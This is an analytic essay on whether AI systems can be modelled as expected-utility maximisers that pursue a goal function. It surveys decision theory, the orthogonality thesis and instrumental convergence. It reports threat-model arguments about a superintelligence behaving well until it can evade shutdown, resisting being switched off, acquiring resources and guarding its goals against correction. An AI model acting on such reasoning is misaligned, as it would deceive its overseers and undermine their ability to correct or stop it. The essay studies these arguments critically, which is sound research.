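# AI systems as rational agents: what it assumes to say that an AI pursues its goal function

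## The claim that an AI pursues what its goal function says

The rational-agent model of artificial intelligence (AI) treats an AI system as having goals and choosing the action it can expect to serve them best. Economists apply the same model to consumers and firms, and much writing on the long-term risks of AI starts from it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper with recommendations for policymakers, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) summarise the model by saying that an AI, as a rational agent, strives for exactly what its goals, or its goal function, specify. Their word for goal function, *Zielfunktion*, is also the usual German term for a mathematical objective function, the quantity that an optimisation procedure maximises or minimises.

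The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation), a think tank, published the paper. The six authors include the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist whose work the paper cites, is a different person.

### What the sentence rests on and what rests on it

The sentence opens a passage on the goals of a general AI, and the passage's warning depends on it. Mannino and colleagues cite a textbook for the sentence, Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory*. They add that an AI can have any goal, so nobody should assume that a superintelligence would care about ethics the way people typically do. For this they cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 defence of the orthogonality thesis, which is Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final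 goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). They then cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" for the claim that agents with very different final goals would share the intermediate goals of preserving themselves and their goals, becoming more intelligent, learning more and gathering resources. They conclude that if the goal function of a new superintelligence gives no value to the welfare of beings that can suffer, the system will cause death and suffering wherever that is useful to it.

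Mannino and colleagues write that whoever builds an AI also fixes its goal, "explicitly or implicitly". They do not explain "implicitly", but two other passages in the paper suggest what it means. One describes a credit-scoring algorithm that discriminates against certain groups although nobody explicitly programmed it to. The other answers the objection that giving an AI human values would amount to enslaving it. They reply that an AI has no goals independent of the process that produced it, and that this process inevitably determines its goals, much as parents shape their children's values whether they mean to or not. Builders are therefore responsible for goals they never wrote down. The phrase "explicitly or implicitly" leaves open how closely those goals match the ones the builders intended.

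The English summary, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now carries a notice that the paper is out of date and does not necessarily represent the foundation's current views. The foundation gives no reasons there and retracts no particular claim. The model is much older than the paper. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces it from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, to twentieth-century economic theory. He calls it the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell thinks the model is unworkable as a basis for further progress because people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly. His objection assumes that the 2015 sentence is true, because the danger he sees in a badly written objective is that a capable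 machine would pursue it.

The argument also uses goals to define intelligence. Mannino and colleagues define general intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals in a wide range of unknown environments, a definition they take from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After surveying some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They considered it superfluous or wrong to add a limit on the agent's resources, as some other definitions do. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explained that they included goals because an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences without any objective.

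Their formal version scores an agent π like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle generate and whose rewards have a finite total. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count most. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is a theoretical definition and is not suited to evaluating real systems directly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it among the leading candidates.

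In this formula, the reward comes with the environment. An agent scores well by pursuing whatever reward each environment provides, which is different from having a goal of its own and keeping it across environments. The 2015 paper needs decision theory to explain what it is to have a goal of one's own.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. Russell applies it to anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. Decision theorists usually require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action. Such an agent prefers one option to another if it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities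 of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* illustrates the arithmetic with a heart transplant. In the simplified case, a patient who declines the operation lives 1.5 years. A patient who accepts it has a 71.2 per cent chance of living 14.8 years, a 13.9 per cent chance of 3.9 years, a 7.8 per cent chance of 2.1 years and a 7.1 per cent chance of about 18 days. The expected value is roughly 11 years, so a patient who wants to maximise expected years of life should have the operation. But utility depends on the agent's own preferences, which may concern more than years of life, so a patient with a strong enough horror of dying within weeks could refuse the transplant and still maximise expected utility.

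Peterson calls this kind of rationality instrumental. It presupposes that the decision maker has an aim, which comes from outside decision theory. The rational act is the one that the decision maker has most reason to expect will fulfil that aim, whether or not it succeeds. In 1700 some 8,000 Swedish troops attacked a Russian army about ten times their number at Narva and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. Peterson counts the decision to attack as right but irrational. "Strives for" is therefore the correct verb in the 2015 sentence, since a rational agent may well fail to get what it wants.

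Peterson's book is also normative, in that it covers what decision makers ought to do. Mannino and colleagues claim what an AI *will* do, and their only link between the two is the phrase "as a rational agent". A textbook can support the claim that a system acts for its goals if it is rational, but we need other evidence to establish whether the AI systems people build are rational in this sense.

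### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematical core of the model is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. They laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
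- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then there is some probability at which a gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers a mixture of L and some third lottery to the same mixture of M and that third lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of *u*. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

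To construct a utility function for a finite number of outcomes, we first rank them from worst to best, which completeness and transitivity allow. We assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each intermediate outcome and some gamble between the best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the intermediate outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. The agent therefore likes every lottery exactly as much as some single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble equals the lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

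Suppose that a delivery program can lose a parcel, deliver it a day late or deliver it on time, with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. The figure 0.6 means that the program is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of punctuality and a 40 per cent chance of loss. The valley road always gets the parcel there late, for an expected utility of 0.6. The mountain road is a coin flip between the best outcome and the worst:

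0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

So the program takes the valley road. If the chance of arriving on time by the mountain road rose to 70 per cent, it would switch. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 does not change the choice, because the outcomes are then worth 1, 3.4 and 5, and the valley road's 3.4 is still more than the coin flip's 3. But if late delivery were worth 0.4 on the original scale, the program would take the mountain road, even though the three outcomes would be ranked as before. The utilities therefore represent how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking alone does not.

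The theorem links two descriptions of an agent, one as having consistent preferences and the other as maximising a quantity. It does not establish that any actual person or machine satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that does satisfy them stores *u* or calculates with it. According to the entry *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility. The axioms also do not restrict the content of the preferences. An agent can satisfy them as easily if it wants to feed refugees as if it wants to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, an aim that John Rawls thought irrational and that Peterson is inclined to defend.

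How demanding the axioms are depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose. On that reading, an agent automatically satisfies completeness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may lack such a judgement about two options. Buchak, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, describes a similar difference in how philosophers use the whole theory. Some want to know how one ought to act, and others want to know what they can learn about a person's mind from that person's actions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot serve as the foundations of decision theory.

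### Five meanings of "goal function"

AI researchers have many near-synonyms for the thing that a system pursues. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, observes that they often use "utility function" and "goal" interchangeably, and lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions and reward functions as equivalents. For a program that an engineer writes by hand, the loose usage may do little harm. For systems that learn, it runs together at least five things:

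- what the designers intended, meaning the state of affairs that they built the system to produce;
- the training objective, the loss or reward by which a learning procedure adjusts the system (in reinforcement learning, a reward function that gives a number for each state or action);
- something represented inside the system, such as a formula, a stored target or a pattern of activity, which the system uses to select its actions, and which counts as a learned goal if training put it there;
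- the function that best predicts the system's behaviour, wherever that behaviour comes from;
- the outcome that the system tends to bring about, whether or not anybody wanted it.

Russell's example of social media shows how much an algorithm's objective can differ from what people intended it to do. A platform might want to show people posts that suit them, but its algorithm maximises clicks. In Russell's account, the algorithm learns to manipulate users into becoming more predictable in what they click on. Nobody asked for this, and it may feed political extremism.

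A mechanical thermostat is about the simplest case. Its designers intended it to keep a room comfortable. It was never trained, so it has no training objective. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens a switch at a temperature set by a dial. The heating works the same way whether or not we call the dial's position a representation of a goal. We can predict well when the boiler comes on by assuming that the thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees". But if it is mounted just above a radiator, the air around the strip stays near 20 degrees while the far side of the room is cold. The result is no longer what the designers intended, and we can predict the heating better by assuming that the thermostat "keeps the strip at 20 degrees".

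The designer of a classic chess program writes its goal function down. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed a formula for scoring a position, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces. It takes the difference between the two sides, with 200 points for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program searches some moves ahead, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it, and plays towards the highest score. The designer wants the program to win, and the formula estimates how well it is doing. Shannon doubted that a simple and exact formula would ever exist. The king's 200 points bring checkmate into the sum, since all the other pieces of one side together are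 worth only 39. But a program that searches four moves ahead will take a queen even if this leads to checkmate on the sixth move. The formula and the search depth are therefore the right basis for predicting the program's next move, though knowing only that it plays to win is enough to predict the result against a beginner.

With a trained language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, none of the five can be inferred from the others. Its developers may intend an honest and helpful assistant. The training objective is first to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a huge body of text and later, usually, to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. After training, the network can compute a reply to a user's question without using the loss or the reward. It consists of billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, and whether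 any pattern among them amounts to a goal has to be determined by experiment. Describing the model as "an assistant that is trying to answer" predicts much of what it writes, but another description may predict better when a user asks it to play the villain in a story. The outcome may be one that nobody intended, such as a tendency towards long-winded answers if the raters preferred long ones.

What the 2015 sentence claims depends on which of these meanings "goal function" has. If the goal function is what the designers intended, the sentence claims that engineers succeed in giving the AI the goals they intended. Mannino and colleagues plainly do not mean that, since they warn that there may be no second chance if a first attempt to give a superintelligence ethical goals fails. If it is the training objective, the sentence is a hypothesis about what learning produces. If it is something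 represented inside the system, the sentence is a hypothesis about mechanism, and researchers can look for that representation. If it is the function that best predicts the system's behaviour, the sentence is close to true by definition, because any behaviour fits some function. It is then more interesting to ask how simple that function is and how well it predicts behaviour in situations nobody has yet observed. If it is the outcome the system tends to bring about, the sentence describes past behaviour and predicts future behaviour only if one adds that the tendency will continue.

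The remark that the process behind an agent determines its goals applies best to learned goals. But a training process can completely determine a system's goals without those goals matching the objective it optimised, just as an upbringing can explain a child's values even if they differ from the parents'.

### Six assumptions

The claim that an AI pursues its goal function can predict what the AI will do only if the AI acts for a goal and six further conditions hold, at least roughly.

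1. There is one goal. Mannino and colleagues write "goals" and "goal function" side by side, and formally the two are compatible, because a single function can combine many aims. It does so by fixing rates of exchange between them, as the delivery program does between lateness and loss.

2. The goal stays the same over time. In the theorem *u* has no date on it. Mannino and colleagues expect a capable AI to guard its goal, since a change of goal could be as bad for the original goal as the system's destruction. Their summary also asks how builders can technically guarantee that goals remain stable, so they do not treat stability as something that comes free with every system.

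3. The ranking of outcomes is complete. For any two states of the world, including ones that no designer imagined, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test case for people is whether it is better that two more of them learn to read or that two more reach the age of sixty.

4. The builders set the goal. "Implicitly" stretches this assumption to cover whatever their methods and data put into the system without their knowledge.

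5. The goal is separate from the agent's beliefs and abilities. In the formula for expected utility, probabilities and utilities are different factors. New information alters the first and leaves the second alone, so one could in principle make an agent cleverer and keep its goal, or keep its cleverness and swap the goal. The orthogonality thesis relies on that separation.

6. The agent has the same goal in every context: in a laboratory test and in ordinary use, with one user and with the next. Mannino and colleagues need this for their answer to people who would simply pull the plug. A superintelligence in danger of being switched off, they argue, would behave as its makers wish until it had found a way to reduce that danger. Its conduct changes once it is safe, and the argument works only if its goal was the same all along.

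## The case for expecting capable AI to maximise expected utility

People who hold this view expect a sufficiently capable AI to meet the six assumptions closely enough that we can predict much of its behaviour from its goal, though they don't think every program meets them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an especially strong claim of this kind in a 2008 conference lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will converge on one architecture, in which an explicit utility function governs what the system does.

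Four separate arguments support expecting capable AI to do something like maximise expected utility. They concern how engineers build AI, how an AI would rebuild itself, which systems survive selection, and what it takes to be good at difficult tasks. They cover different kinds of system, so an argument that applies to some AIs may not apply to others.

### Engineers build machines to meet objectives

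Russell's "standard model" is partly a description of what engineers do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives two examples. A problem-solving program receives a cost function and a test for whether it has reached the goal, then finds the sequence of actions that passes the test at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learner receives a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, then learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises expected discounted reward. An AI built this way pursues an objective because engineers designed it to.

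Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that if designers can engineer an agent's goal system so that it stably pursues the goal they set, we can predict that the agent will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent agent will do so more resourcefully. The argument assumes that the builders set the goal, that the goal does not change, and that it is separate from the agent's beliefs and abilities. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers give to an AI, from a descriptive one, which summarises preferences that an agent has for other reasons. If the function is prescriptive, programmers can change the AI's goal by replacing the function. Armstrong accepts that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans do not work this way.

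The design argument is strongest for programs that consult a written objective whenever they choose, such as route planners and chess engines. With reinforcement learning, engineers give the reward function to the learning procedure, and establishing what the finished policy pursues takes further evidence. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day because it sees them as caring only about expected reward, so that such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. It adds that they might never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. The paper's warnings concern a future architecture whose utility function assigns value to states of the world.

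A written objective and a thorough search are not enough to make a program dangerous. Omohundro said that a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. That is right about Shannon's program, which compares board positions and cannot represent its own power supply. Omohundro's robot differs because it can reason about the world in which somebody might unplug it.

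### A self-improving system would put its goals in order

The main argument of Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) applies to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". It begins with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve some goal. Once the system is capable enough, one of those actions is to rewrite its own software. A more efficient algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to make that change. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would do harm for just as long, judged by its current goal.

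The system therefore has reason to study itself before it changes anything and to work out what its goals are, since its builders may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. If it has more than one goal, say playing chess and playing checkers, it also has to decide how much of one it would give up for more of the other, and a utility function records those trade-offs.

Omohundro then cites the expected utility theorem for the claim that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. Competitors in nature and in markets exploit such inconsistencies, but only those they have already found. An AI that examines its own structure could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro expects it to remove them if doing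 so doesn't take too many resources. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls an argument along these lines "surprisingly simple".

An agent with a utility function would then have reason to protect it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, after which it works against everything it used to want. He allows three exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored copy, so that the agent best satisfies the function by rewriting that copy. Or the function might take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting the parts it will never use. Finally, in an exception he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its opponents as a deterrent. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal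 Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds bargains made under pressure. For example, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

This argument is attractive because, if it works, three of the six assumptions follow from it. A self-improving AI would end up with a single, complete and stable set of priorities, even if its builders didn't give it one. But the argument applies only to an AI that already acts for goals, can foresee the effects of changing itself and can make those changes. It doesn't apply to a network whose developers make all the changes, at least until the network can influence what they do.

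Bostrom agrees with much of Omohundro's conclusion but doubts that agents would always bother to become fully consistent. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of repairing them. Even if we were sure that an AI would make its preferences consistent, the argument would leave open which utility function it would end up with, and so what it would want most. The traveller can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and the favourite city will be Memphis, New York or Chicago depending on which one is reversed.

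### Selection favours systems that reach their ends

Omohundro's talk uses evolution and markets mainly as a contrast to self-improvement, but they also support a separate argument. Any process that repeatedly keeps the systems that reliably reach some end, and discards the rest, will tend to produce systems that are good at reaching ends. Natural selection has done this to animals, and developers do it to neural networks in training.

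Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make an evolutionary argument in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think evolution kept producing animals that behave as though they want things because a general strategy for reaching an outcome works against more obstacles than a fixed routine does. Even a little planning helps animals much less clever than humans. Otherwise, they say, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. They expect useful machinery of this kind to build up in AI too.

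Lukas Gloor, who also co-wrote the 2015 policy paper, makes a similar point about developers in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Most people settle for food or a job that is good enough, whereas a chess computer looks for the best move it can find in the time it has. Gloor concludes that pressure to build more powerful AI is pressure to build more powerful maximisers.

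This argument covers trained networks and does not require them to rewrite themselves, but it supports less than the 2015 sentence claims. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system trained towards some target need not want that target. Humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which in the ancestral environment led to having many descendants. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to maximise their genetic fitness, but the invention of birth control would have shown otherwise. Soares therefore gives up the assumption that builders set the goal. He also describes humans as having a messy collection of goals, so his example does not support the assumption of a single goal either.

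Selection also works only on what happens while it is going on. Omohundro says that evolution and markets put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are exploiting at the time. Similarly, an inconsistency that never hurt a network's performance in training could survive in the finished system. We should therefore expect trained systems to be good at achieving goals in situations like those of their training, which is a much weaker claim than saying they have one utility function that covers every possible outcome.

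### Being good at hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a claim about what difficult tasks require. They explain in *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the supplement, that an AI "wants" something in their sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has feelings.

*The Road to Wanting* builds the case in stages. A rock that rolls downhill does not want to reach the bottom, but if an object kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, we would start to say that it wanted to. A thermostat steers a little, since it can keep a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater for ever.

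Yudkowsky and Soares then discuss the digger wasps that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating the trick forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A beaver is probably more flexible still. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that it can treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work, and can learn to avoid twigs that look like the ones that broke.

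Yudkowsky and Soares think that minds under pressure to perform gradually acquire a model of their surroundings, a way of searching through possible plans, and a way of judging where each plan would lead. The last of these is in effect a goal. A driver who has memorised a list of turns can follow only one route, and needs all three to work out a new one. On this view, an AI that can carry out a long project despite unforeseen obstacles already has what they call wanting, however its developers built it.

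Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. If the objection is that computers have no desires, Yudkowsky and Soares can agree, because they define wanting by behaviour. A commenter on Soares's post raised a stronger objection, that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that the person would still be pursuing the goal of answering the question.

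This reply preserves the claim that competence requires some goal, whatever the system's architecture, but the goal only has to last as long as a task. A system could want to answer one question and then want to answer the next, and be extremely good at both, without having any goal that outlasts an answer. To conclude that an AI behaves well in the laboratory because it is waiting for its chance, we also have to assume that the same goal persists across tasks and contexts.

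### The orthogonality thesis

None of these arguments establishes what an AI's goal will be, and Bostrom argues that its intelligence doesn't determine this either. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and he thinks an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, an agent could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan well enough to be dangerous.

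Armstrong points out that the thesis is false if we take it literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could hardly function. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

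Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. We can attach a reward to any goal that we can measure, and an ideal reward maximiser such as AIXI would pursue it. AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers that designs a real-world AI to serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goals, this agent would fail to design such an AI, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too.

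Armstrong next considers human-level AI, without assuming a separate utility function. If any human has ever had a certain goal, he argues, we could build a human-level AI with a similar one, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he gives the example of a person with a gun to their head, who will put great skill into whatever the gunman demands. A programmer could build both roles into one AI. One part would only need to measure progress towards a goal and punish failure, and the other would need to be clever and anxious to avoid punishment.

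To argue that a superintelligence could have any goal, Armstrong imagines an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If it were connected to a human-level AI with any goal, that AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that serves its goal best. The two together would form a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that nobody could build an oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, to suggest that greater skill wouldn't by itself change a computer's goal.

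I find no obvious flaw in the oracle example as a proof that such a combination is possible, provided predictions can be separated from goals.

Engineers who assemble a system from parts can choose its goals separately from its capabilities. It is less clear that this can be done for a network that acquires its skills and motives in the same training process. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do not prove the orthogonality thesis for the AIs that people could build. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

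Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also treats the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible. Its strong form is that an agent pursuing a goal need be no more complicated than the goal requires. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out at least as well. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis is equally a reason to think a nice AI is possible. We cannot infer from it which of the possible AIs people are likely to build.

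### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom pairs this thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
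- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to promote its present goal later if it still has that goal.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost anything.

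Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. He notes that filing a tax return helps people with many other aims, but nobody has a drive to do it. Other considerations can also outweigh each of these reasons. An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has attached itself to a rock. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as the others share its goal. If rivals have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may gain nothing by trying to expand.

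Bostrom's most striking example depends on maximisation. Even if an expected-utility maximiser only wants to make 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources after making them to check and recheck that there really are 32, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent satisfied with being 99 per cent sure would stop. An agent doesn't have to be a maximiser to have a reason to preserve itself, since it has to survive to meet even modest standards. But it does need a goal that extends into the future, and the competence argument on its own supports expecting such a goal only until the task is finished.

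### Building the goal into the definition of intelligence

Gloor combines most of these ideas, and his essay shows how a definition can take the place of an argument. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and adds that his usage "presupposes rationality, or goal-optimization in an agent's thinking and acting". Someone with a high IQ who is overconfident or lacks willpower may therefore not count as very intelligent. Later he rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI might reason its way to morality because, according to his definition, making a system more intelligent only gives it more power to pursue its goals and does not change them. His example is a superintelligent spam filter that fully understands why people would object to being killed, but kills them anyway because this is the safest way to reduce spam.

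Gloor writes that increasing an agent's intelligence improves its ability to pursue its goals. Magnus Vinding, responding to Gloor's essay in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, objects that "intelligence" sometimes means the ability to achieve goals and sometimes means cognitive ability. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he points out, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. Vinding argues that Gloor's claim is a tautology if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. If it means cognitive ability, the claim has some content but is no longer obvious, because an agent might do better to invest in something other than thinking.

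Vinding also asks why we should expect a highly capable system to serve one supreme goal. Omohundro's chess robot would need an enormous range of intellectual tools to acquire resources and defend itself. Such tools are hard to build, and Vinding thinks making them all serve chess would be harder still. Some might have subgoals, such as keeping the larger system intact, that could eventually displace the original goal. He compares such a system to humans, whose drives compete.

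Vinding's other main objection is to the phrase "by default". Gloor writes that unless people deliberately design AIs to share our values, the AIs' objectives will in all likelihood be orthogonal to ours, and he cites Armstrong. But Armstrong's thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. Vinding expects a lot of programming effort and market pressure to go into making software do what people want. He notes that the earlier versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all had the goal of winning at Go, and that the hard part was making them better at it. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, and nobody has such a definition of what people want from a general assistant, so the example is weaker than it looks. Vinding's rebellion of the subgoals is also only a possibility, and he offers no example of it in software.

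He is right about the definition, though. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it follows at most that intelligence does not consist in having any particular goal. It does not follow that making a system more intelligent will leave its goals unchanged. That is a causal claim, which may be true of some methods and false of others. A faster processor leaves a chess engine's scoring formula unchanged, but further training of a neural network changes the same numbers that produce both its skills and whatever goals it has. Yudkowsky remarks that defining intelligence to exclude paperclip maximisers would not change what a paperclip maximiser does. By the same reasoning, defining intelligence to include goal-optimisation does not make a capable system an optimiser.

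Elsewhere in the essay, Gloor argues that an AI will try to prevent changes to its goals, because it judges every option by the goals it has now and so will see a change as a potential disaster. This is Omohundro's argument, and it applies to an AI that already has lasting goals and enough control over its own development to protect them.

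## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

The arguments for expecting capable AI to maximise expected utility treat a goal as something a system has that causes its behaviour. On a different view, we attribute a goal to a system because this helps us predict its behaviour, and we are right to do so as long as the predictions succeed. Researchers who take this view can study a thermostat, a mouse and a language model in the same way, without first finding out how each works. The difficulty with this view is that for any behaviour, there is some utility function that fits it.

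### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Suppose somebody connects a robot's motors to a random number generator, so that it only twitches. We film it for an hour and then define a utility function that gives one point for each movement on the film, at the moment the robot made it, and nothing for any other movement. The robot has maximised this utility function, although nobody would say it was trying to do anything.

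The same trick works for any fixed policy. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, we can define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system gets a point at every step, and a system that ever acted differently would get fewer. The trick works only if utilities can depend on the whole history, including the system's own actions, and not just on the state of the world, such as how many parcels have arrived. We cannot simply ban utility functions over histories, because an agent can care about how something came about, for example whether it kept a promise.

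The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this problem against a common argument that a capable advanced AI will act as if it had a utility function, since otherwise others could exploit it, and will therefore pursue goals. Shah objects that the twitching robot also acts as if it had a utility function, so acting this way does not imply pursuing goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence still pushes AI towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if Grace is right, we cannot predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because this is true of everything.

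*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the data it was fitted to so closely that it is no use for new data. The robot's utility function is as long as the film, and we can extend it by a second only after watching the robot for another second. By contrast, "It wants to win at chess" is a short description that applies to positions nobody has yet seen.

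### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this test for attributing goals decades before anyone applied it to language models. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) summarises two of his strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction. We take the intentional stance when we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett also described a design stance, which bases predictions on what the thing is for.

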